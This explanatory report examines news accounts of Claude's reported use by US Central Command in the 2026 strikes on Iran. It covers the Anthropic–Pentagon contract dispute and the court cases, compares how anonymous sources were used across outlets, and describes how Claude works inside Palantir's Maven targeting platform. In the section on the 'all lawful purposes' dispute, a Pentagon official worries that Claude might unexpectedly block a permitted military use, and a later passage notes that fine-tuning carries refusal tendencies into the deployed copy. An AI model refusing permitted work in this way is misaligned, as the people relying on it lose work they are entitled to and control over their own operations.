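# Claude's reported tasks in the US Operation Epic Fury strikes on Iran

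## The strikes on Iran and the order to stop using Claude

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East, ran the American campaign, called Operation Epic Fury. The day before the bombing began, President Donald Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the San Francisco AI company that makes Claude. Claude is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and can answer questions about material a user gives it. Within days, news organizations reported that the military had used Claude in the attack despite the order. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, two people familiar with the military's use of AI confirmed this and said the use was continuing, while the Pentagon had not said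 exactly how Claude was being used.

American officers mostly use Claude through other companies' products. The relevant product here is the Maven Smart System (Maven) from Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software. Maven combines intelligence data for the US military, displays it on a map and helps users choose and track targets.

### How Claude reached classified networks

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as more safety-conscious than its rivals, but the company also took on military work. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates its support for American forces to June 2024. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War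 on Iran* (2026) dates Claude's integration with Maven to "late 2024". The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April 2026 appeals court order confirming that Claude's use in "various military operations" began in 2024.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later lawsuit, gives the fullest public account of what followed. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used "Claude Gov", a set of models for national security users, through partner platforms. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

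Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* describes Claude as the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks. In early 2026, according to the article, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok worked only in unclassified settings. A senior official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly.

According to the court record, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov logs risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The company therefore could not have checked from its own records what CENTCOM asked Claude to do in the Iran strikes, and only the military and its contractors could have checked.

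### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over a new platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to compromise.

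In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's current name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) defended the two limits on different grounds. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without any human involvement, might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, he argued that the law has gaps. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

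The definition of an autonomous weapon is narrow and excludes software that proposes a target to an officer, who then decides. Amodei listed with pride what the military already did with Claude, including intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, and operational planning. Most of what the press later reported about Claude's use in the Iran strikes would fall within the uses Anthropic accepted.

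Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and lead negotiator, answered that Anthropic's worries were irrelevant because the law already forbids the Pentagon to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and its internal policies already restrict fully autonomous weapons. Beyond that, he told CBS News, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

On surveillance, this misses Amodei's argument that some mass surveillance is legal. The limit also seems to have had practical consequences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Michael, in the last hours, was still suggesting that Anthropic allow the analysis of some bulk data on Americans. On weapons, the Pentagon was pointing to a policy it can rewrite alone, whereas it would need Anthropic's consent to change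 a contract.

The Pentagon had a better argument, though, about who decides how the military uses Claude, which does not depend on what the law already covers. The senior official who spoke to Axios said that the boundaries of both categories were unclear, and that the military could not work if it had to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or if Claude unexpectedly blocked one. Hegseth made much the same point to Anthropic in person, saying that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department.

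Relations had worsened further after the military used Claude, through Palantir, in the earlier raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The same official claimed that an Anthropic executive afterwards asked Palantir about it in a way that implied disapproval, which Anthropic flatly denied. The court record includes what appears to be the same episode, without naming the operation. Both sides accept there that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use.

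### From the deadline to the first strikes

On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon's formal label for a supplier that endangers security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second as a necessity. He published his refusal on 26 February.

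At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. In the same post he gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the supply-chain risk designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael was on the phone with Anthropic when Hegseth made the announcement, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's source.

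Late that evening Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a deal to put his company's models on classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said it allowed the "all lawful use" that the Pentagon had wanted from Anthropic. Both descriptions may be accurate if the agreement ties these limits to existing law and policy, as Altman's wording suggests.

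The bombing of Iran began the next day, Saturday 28 February.

### Why use on 28 February did not by itself breach the order

Trump told agencies in general to stop using Anthropic's products at once, but he made an exception for those, "like the Department of War", that were already using them. Hegseth was more explicit in his post, writing that Anthropic would continue to provide its services to his department for up to six months, "to allow for a seamless transition". The military was one day into that period when it used Claude in the strikes on 28 February, so the text of the order does not support reading that use as open disobedience.

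On 27 February the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude with immediate effect. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. But the Pentagon's chief information officer didn't tell the department to remove Anthropic's products until 5 March, and gave it 180 days to do so, which would have run to 1 September.

On 5 March, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, so that forces would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

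Neither post limits the phase-out to winding down existing work, so using Claude in a new war did not violate the order. It does give some reason to doubt how seriously anyone took the alleged danger, since the Pentagon was relying in combat on a product it was about to declare a security risk.

### The supply-chain risk designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about draft contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." The day after, Michael said publicly that there was no active negotiation, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*.

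Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge his actions in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert such a system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Challenges under the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

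Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures against Anthropic on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Her March injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it left the department free to move to other suppliers by lawful means.

Anthropic lost its challenge in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation, citing the "active military conflict", and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The Pentagon may therefore continue removing Claude and may bar Anthropic's products from its contract work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). In August, Lin blocked Trump's separate, wider ban, which covered civilian agencies (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*,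 2026).

The judges differed on whether Anthropic could sabotage its own model. The Pentagon first argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access once a model is in place. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might build its preferences into a model before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". Lin had answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Her point about testing seems strong on the facts, but the D.C. Circuit was deciding how much to defer to a defense secretary in wartime, and it deferred heavily.

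On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

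### The scale of the war and where it stands

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracked the campaign daily, cites an unnamed US official's count of nearly 900 American and Israeli strikes in the first 12 hours. Israel said it had hit 500 targets. A senior US official said that American strikes concentrated on Iran's missile program and launchers, while Israel targeted senior officials as well as missiles. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died on the first day. Because the two militaries divided the work, anyone linking Claude to a particular strike has to establish first that the strike was American.

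According to a White House tally of 8 April, reported by Klare, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The largest group listed was command-and-control sites, at over 2,000, followed by air defenses (1,500) and industrial sites (1,450). The White House described all the targets as legitimate military targets, but news organizations documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

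A ceasefire in April ended the heaviest phase of the war but not the war itself. In late June an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and several days of strikes and counterstrikes followed before the two sides agreed to halt, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). But by 10 July the United States had attacked Iran on two days of that week, Al Jazeera reported in a story carried in Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran war* (2026). In November Trump called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in negotiations. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, took this as Trump's clearest signal yet that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting.

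The United States and Iran had not reached a settlement by 7 December, when ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described talks as stalled despite a memorandum of understanding they had signed in June. The two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. The United States said it was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran continued to claim control of the Strait of Hormuz and responsibility for attacks on ships passing through it.

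## What the newspapers reported and who their sources were

### The Wall Street Journal names three tasks

The Wall Street Journal published the first report, *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), as a short item in its live coverage on 28 February, the day the bombing began. The newspaper began by stating that Trump had attacked Iran "with the help of those very same tools" he had just told the government to give up. "People familiar with the matter", whose number the newspaper did not give, confirmed that commands around the world, including CENTCOM, use Claude. They said CENTCOM uses it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". CENTCOM declined to comment on the specific systems in its operation against Iran.

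Other outlets repeated that list widely, so its exact wording matters. The sentence is in the present tense ("The command uses the tool"), and the rest of it concerns the months of growing tension between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Taken alone, it describes CENTCOM's general practice. The opening line does place Claude in the attack, but it names no task or source.

The two statements, that CENTCOM used Claude in the attack and that it uses Claude for three tasks, do not establish that it used Claude for all three in the attack. That is plausible, since a headquarters has little reason to drop its usual tools on the first day of a war. But officers could have simulated battle scenarios with Claude during the weeks of planning and then used it only to get through incoming reports on the day of the attack.

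Four days later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson quoted the three tasks in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) and credited the Journal, but wrote that CENTCOM had used Claude for them "during the strikes".

### Axios, Reuters and CBS News confirm the use but not the tasks

On the morning of Sunday 1 March, Axios (2026) reported in its newsletter that the United States had used Claude the day before "to support Operation Epic Fury". It cited "sources familiar with the Pentagon's operations", again without saying how many. Axios's sources said Claude was used in the attack itself, a claim the Journal did not quite attribute to its own sources. But "support" could mean anything from choosing targets to planning fuel deliveries, and the newsletter included no comment on the matter from CENTCOM or Anthropic.

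The news agency Reuters then reported, citing a single source, that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's services, including Claude, during the attack. Rediff's *US used Anthropic AI in strikes against Iran* (2026) dates the Reuters report to the same Sunday. Reuters said it could not find out what the military did with the tools, and neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic immediately answered its questions.

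In *US uses Anthropic AI, B-2 bombers and suicide drones in Iran strikes*, Free Malaysia Today's reprint of a Reuters report, a summary line under the headline cites "defence officials" as saying that AI tools supported intelligence work. But the Reuters text below it cites only one unnamed source, whom Reuters does not call an official, and does not mention any task.

CBS News credited the Journal with the story but had two sources of its own, who said the military was still using Claude after the first weekend. They did not name a task either. CBS also asked the Israeli military about Claude and got no reply, so its report left open whether Israel was using the model too.

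CBS cites a named official, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, as saying that the department uses Claude to synthesize documents and make logistics and supply chains more efficient, "among other tasks" in CBS's paraphrase. He was describing the whole department's use, probably before the war. CBS dates its interview with him to Friday 27 February, and Axios dates it to Thursday. If the description comes from that interview, it cannot confirm how CENTCOM used Claude on Saturday. It is also consistent with the Journal's list, because "among other tasks" could include targeting.

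### The Washington Post places Claude inside Maven

The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* had appeared by 4 March, when The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, cited the Post's reporting. The Post's article is the most detailed account of Claude's part in the war and the only early report to describe Claude working inside Maven. The Post spoke to three people familiar with the system, but attributes only one of its claims to all three.

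| Who said it | What they said | Which tool they meant |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | It draws insights from classified data and helps with real-time targeting and the ranking of targets in Iran | Maven |
| Two people | Over the past year it came into daily use across most of the military | Claude paired with Maven |
| Two people | During planning for a possible strike on Iran, it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them | "Maven, powered by Claude" |
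| Two people | This is its first use in major war operations | Claude |
| One person | It speeds up the campaign, makes it harder for Iran to strike back and turns weeks of planning into real-time operations | Maven and Claude together |
| One person | They evaluate a strike after it has begun | "The AI tools" |
| One person | If Amodei told the military to stop using it, the government would use its powers to keep it until a replacement was ready | "The AI system" |

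The claim with the broadest support is about Maven alone. The Post cites a 2024 talk by a Navy admiral, who said commanders used earlier versions of Maven in the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. That was years before anyone connected Claude to Maven, so what the three people said about Maven could be true even if nobody used Claude in the war.

The Post's sentence about hundreds of targets is the strongest specific claim in the early coverage, and it comes from two anonymous sources. It credits "Maven, powered by Claude" without separating what each program did. Maven could have produced the list with its other software while Claude summarized the results for the user, or Claude could have done the ranking itself. The sources may have known which happened, but the Post's wording fits both. The sentence also describes planning before the war. "Hundreds" is fewer than the 1,000 targets that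 US forces hit in the first 24 hours, and the Post does not say how many of the suggestions officers accepted.

It is also unclear whether "two of the people" refers to the same two each time. The claims from only one person deserve even more caution, and the last of them is a prediction about what the government would do.

The Post drew on public announcements about Claude's integration with Maven as well as its interviews. It also reported that "the system" had generated proposed targets, tracked logistics and summarized intelligence from the field, a description that again does not separate Claude's work from Maven's. According to Oninvest's summary of the article, *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, the Pentagon did not answer the newspaper's questions about Maven's role, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

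The magazine WIRED could not independently verify that Maven relies on Claude. The Post may still be right, but readers have to rely largely on unnamed sources for that claim.

On 5 March, Bloomberg partly supported the link. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, cited people familiar with the operations who said that the campaign was using Maven and that Claude was among the large language models installed on it. They said Claude was working well and had become "central" to the operations against Iran, but did not say what it was doing. Anthropic declined to comment and Palantir did not immediately respond. Manson mentions the Post's earlier report, but the sources appear to be Bloomberg's own.

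### Later sources disagree about Claude's main job

In the second week of March, two outlets described a more modest role for Claude. A source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude told The Independent that it helps personnel understand a large volume of intelligence reports faster than a person could, and that it does not decide which targets to strike. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* quotes a source "directly familiar" with Claude's military capabilities, who said that Claude's main task is sifting intelligence reports and that people still drive the targeting process. The accounts are so similar that both may come from the same person.

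The same CBS report says that AI programs, including Anthropic's, are "likely" in use against Iran, although the network had already confirmed this. Much of the report's detail comes from experts and former officials describing what the military would probably do with such tools. Their accounts of AI building target packages and assessing damage "nearly instantly" are informed guesses about AI in general and should not count as reports about Claude.

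CNN's account in early May was closer to the Post's. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cited "multiple sources familiar with US operations" who said that "AI tools like Anthropic's Claude" had gone through the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The word "like" makes it hard to tell whether Claude itself flagged the targets or was just the best-known example of the tools that did.

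These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If an officer asks Claude to list the missile sites mentioned in a thousand intelligence reports, the officer could call this summarizing reports and a colleague could call it target identification. The accounts disagree mainly about whether Claude also ranked the sites or proposed them for attack. The Post's two sources come closest to saying it did. The sources for The Independent and CBS rule out only that it made the decision.

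About a week into the war, the Journal published a longer article, but it adds little about Claude. According to The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, the Journal article describes AI helping to gather intelligence, select targets, plan missions and assess damage. The Journal quotes several people by name, including the Pentagon's first AI chief and an Israeli colonel. They were discussing military AI as a whole, including software that recognizes vehicles in images, which is a different technology from a language model.

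### What officials said on the record

Manson also interviewed Captain Timothy Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman. He said the command uses "a variety of AI tools" to first screen incoming data, pull information out of its systems and generate "points of interest" for analysts. He would not name the tools or the companies that supply them. He said the tools "do not replace" human leaders "or make targeting decisions."

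Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, described the military's use of AI in a video on 11 March, by which time American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He said that "advanced AI tools" help the command "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and can reduce to seconds work that used to take hours or days. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he added. He did not name any particular system, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that he had met teams who were "employing AI every single day", according to Lokmat Times (2026).

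Pentagon officials gave Congress a similar account. *The US is waging AI-assisted war on Iran. Here's how* (Mayes-Osterman, 2026) cited a person with knowledge of a closed House briefing on 25 March, where officials reportedly told lawmakers that the military had used AI to manage data but not for final target selection. Hegseth later told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reported.

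All these assurances are about who makes the final choice. The Post's sources never said that Claude made that choice, only that Maven with Claude had suggested and ranked targets. Their account and the statements of every official quoted here can therefore both be true. Hawkins's "points of interest" may even be a cautious name for something like those suggested targets.

In the early weeks, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, admitted in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* that he did not know enough to say whether a person always approves a strike. "My plate is full already," he said. The committee's senior Democrat, Adam Smith, said he would push for classified briefings.

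After the air campaign, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, publicly confirmed that the operation had "leveraged Palantir's Maven Smart System" to carry out its strikes. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports, citing a Pentagon spokesperson, that use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the operation, and that users used about 20 billion tokens in one day. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so people were clearly using language models on Maven heavily. The spokesperson declined to give examples from the Iran campaign.

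Neither official named Claude. On 1 April, Mayes-Osterman described Claude as the only chatbot configured to run on Maven. If that is right, much of this traffic must have gone through Claude, but Bloomberg's sources said there were several language models on the system. The token count also seems to cover users across the department, not only those planning strikes on Iran.

Colonel Arlon Smith, a Marine officer, came closer to connecting Claude and Maven on the record when he told the defense publication Janes on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not be using Claude as part of Maven. In *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Rozouvan and Barton quote him citing the department's guidance against Claude models. His statement suggests that Claude had been an option within Maven, but it does not show what CENTCOM did with Claude.

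Officials have confirmed that CENTCOM used AI against Iran, that the military used Maven for the strikes, and that the Pentagon uses Claude for documents and logistics. None of the officials quoted in these reports confirmed or denied that CENTCOM used Claude for a particular task in the strikes. The Pentagon had a motive to deny it, since it was calling Anthropic a security risk at the time, so its silence is perhaps weak evidence that the reports are right. But CENTCOM refused to name any of its AI tools, so its refusal to name Claude is very little evidence either way.

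### Why ten reports are not ten confirmations

Within a week dozens of headlines linked Claude to the bombing, which made the story look better established than it was. A newspaper that says Claude identified targets "according to the Wall Street Journal" is relying on the Journal's sources. If those sources were mistaken, every newspaper that repeated the claim is mistaken too.

Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026) says the military is "reportedly still using" Claude but gives no sources of its own for this. The National relied on the Journal and the Post, and asked Anthropic and the Pentagon for comment but received none. Such articles help date the original reports but add no evidence about Claude.

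The Journal, Axios, Reuters, CBS, the Post, Bloomberg, The Independent and CNN had their own sources. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) mentions another, a Pentagon logistics programmer who told a local outlet, Week in Worcester, that the department had been building "a Claude-based system" into many core operational decisions. Together, these sources are fairly strong evidence that the military used Claude in the campaign, but the evidence for any particular task is much weaker because Axios, Reuters, Bloomberg and the first CBS report named no tasks.

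Even reports with separate sourcing may not be fully independent. The same official can speak to four newspapers, and readers can't tell because all of them withhold the name. CBS and Bloomberg also published after the Journal, so any source they asked to confirm its story may have drawn partly on having read it.

Details also changed as outlets repeated them. NOTUS attributed to the Journal a report that the military had used Anthropic's software "to plan thousands of bombings", far more than the 28 February item contains. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) quotes the Post's sentence about hundreds of suggested targets but replaces "two of the people" with "citing sources". It presents the result as 1,000 targets "selected and sorted by their military value", whereas the Post had given 1,000 as the number of targets struck.

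The expert in ABC News' *AI supported US targeting in Iran strikes, expert says* (2026) was a journalist, Madison Mills, who covers AI for Axios. ABC broadcast an interview with her on 2 March about how the military had used Claude for "intelligence analysis and targeting". Axios's newsletter the day before did not mention any task.

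## How Claude fits into the Maven Smart System

Most detailed reporting on Iran credits Maven and Claude together, so Claude's share in any task depends on how the two programs divide the work. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a full technical description. The most useful public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank whose researchers also read unpublished Palantir documents.

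### From drone footage to a targeting system

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with drone video. US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. Satellite images added to the backlog. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images. Project Maven turned to computer vision, software that detects objects in images, to make the first pass and leave analysts to check the results.

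Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. Palantir took its place and, over the following years, turned a tool for sorting video into a platform that also handles other kinds of intelligence and helps plan strikes. "Maven" is still the name of the whole Pentagon program, including its image-recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that uses those models. In press reports on Iran, "Maven" usually means the platform.

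In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (the headquarters, such as CENTCOM, that run American military operations), according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A year later the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

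### The parts of Maven

Maven starts from data that other systems collect. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to a book on Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted communications and written documents. Many came from systems with incompatible formats. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

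Computer-vision models then scan the images. When one detects a possible target, Maven draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen, and a person confirms or rejects the label. Claude is part of Maven's text functions. From 2022, the Pentagon's AI office managed those functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, produced the computer-vision models.

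Maven puts everything on one shared map. Klare reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that this "single visualization tool" had replaced eight or nine systems. The AI chief gave a looser count in September, "six, eight, ten", which Croxton (2026) quotes in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

A user can also plan an attack from the map. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected object and Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons in the area. A recommendation algorithm can rank them, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the sensor feeds to judge what it hit, which is the first step in assessing the strike. Defense One summarizes Maven's functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the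 damage.

None of these functions strictly needs a language model. Comparing aircraft by distance and fuel takes only arithmetic on a database, and the detection models were trained on images. The best evidence that Maven was already powerful without Claude comes from a Georgetown University study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which CSIS quotes. In the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

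A hundredfold saving in staff deserves some suspicion, especially when it comes from an exercise. An exercise is easier than a war because planners know roughly what it will contain, and nobody dies if they misread an image. Claude became part of Maven only in late 2024, so it can account for little or none of the saving.

### What a language model adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). The documents CSIS reviewed describe several tools built on AIP. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Agent Studio provides assistants with access to the users' organization's information and software. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building small functions that run on a language model.

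Some of the uses are routine. One Maven feature helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with foreign governments, and it includes a library of disclosure policies that runs on a language model. An officer could use Claude in Maven only for this, without working on targeting, and it would still be accurate to say that the military used Claude in Maven during the strikes.

Suppose an officer wants to know which Iranian air-defense radars near a planned flight route have moved since yesterday. Palantir has not published the exact steps Maven takes to answer such a question, but software of this kind usually works as follows, and the tools CSIS describes fit this pattern.

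1. The officer types the question into a chat window. The language model cannot answer it alone, because its training ended months earlier and included none of yesterday's intelligence.
2. AIP searches Maven's data for relevant records, leaving out any that this officer lacks permission to see.
3. AIP passes the question and the records to the language model as one long piece of text.
4. The model writes an answer from that text. If it needs something more, such as the distance from each radar to the route, it writes a request for another tool. AIP runs the tool and passes the result back, and this can happen several times before the model produces an answer.
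5. The officer reads the answer, checks it against the records if there is time, and decides what to do.

Mistakes can enter at nearly every step. If the search misses a record, the answer may be incomplete even if it reads well. The model can misread a report or make up a detail. If a record is out of date, the model will usually repeat the old information because it has nothing newer to check against.

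The fourth step also helps explain why the anonymous accounts are so hard to interpret. When the officer asks which aircraft should hit a radar, an older ranking algorithm may compare the options, and the language model may only put the result into a sentence. But on the screen, the recommendation appears to come from the chatbot. An officer could therefore honestly tell a reporter that Claude recommended the aircraft, and a Palantir engineer could honestly disagree.

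*AIP for Defense*, a 2023 Palantir demonstration, shows the same division of labor in a fictional battle. Computer vision detects enemy activity and raises an alert, which the chatbot helps an analyst interpret. The analyst asks what is going on, and the chatbot replies with relevant information and proposed courses of action, meaning alternative plans for a commander. The analyst uses the same window to move parts of a plan forward.

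This was marketing for a product that Palantir was still developing, and CSIS describes it as an illustration of planned capabilities. It predates Palantir's partnership with Anthropic and does not show Claude.

Some evidence suggests that the real system came to resemble it. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He said the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer vision. In March 2026 Palantir published an example in which Maven passed detections from drone sensors to an AIP assistant, which suggested next steps. Batir is the better witness because he had no obvious need to advertise Palantir's product. But he too was describing what such models can do, not what CENTCOM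 did with one.

Estimates of the speed gained are weaker still. An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold increase, but it is unclear which stage of targeting the official meant or how anyone measured the gains. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, claims a much larger gain. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports his claim that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If the 50 worked ordinary office hours, that is about a thousandth of the labor. Sankar gave the figure in the same October interview in which he said that Claude had already been replaced, so it cannot be used to measure Claude's contribution.

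### What Anthropic can see or change on a classified network

Palantir's commercial customers choose from a catalog of language models in AIP, but Maven runs on classified networks, which CSIS says severely limit the choice.

When an ordinary customer uses Claude, the question travels over the internet to computers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, and the answer travels back. A classified cloud consists of data centers that a cloud company operates for the government, separate from the public internet, so a copy of the model must be installed inside it. A language model is a very large file of numbers, and once that file is installed, the government's users can send it questions without any message reaching Anthropic.

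The best sources on Anthropic's lack of access to its deployed models are the sworn statements in its lawsuits. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, filed one on 20 March. According to a summary in LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), he denied any backdoor and stated that Anthropic's staff cannot log in to the military's systems. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company made the same argument to the appeals court in Washington in April.

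Anthropic had an interest in this description being believed. But the government had at least as strong an interest in disproving it and, as Judge Lin noted, did not dispute it. That is better evidence that the description is accurate than the fact that it was given under oath.

Anthropic's influence comes before it hands the model over. Ramasamy also declared that Anthropic had fine-tuned a Claude Sonnet model to suit the classified environment, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Fine-tuning is additional training that adjusts how a finished model behaves. The copy in the classified cloud retains any behavior Anthropic trained into the model, including a tendency to refuse certain requests.

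Since Anthropic could not watch for violations, its two contractual limits were harder to police than the public argument suggested.

Anthropic also could not have simply switched Claude off in the Iran campaign. One of the Washington Post's sources expected the government to use its powers to keep the technology, but keeping the copies already installed would not have required those powers, at least technically. The government would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to get new versions and engineers to fix problems.

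### Was Claude an add-on?

Defense One argues that Claude "appears to be an add-on to Maven, not a necessary component". It points out that Maven's tools for combining data and assessing strikes are older than any large language model, and that AIP already offered other models before Claude reached the classified networks. It also cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says that Claude helps to coordinate Maven's other modules and AI models. In his view, Claude does not directly recommend targets and is more like a sophisticated interface that simplifies the operator's job.

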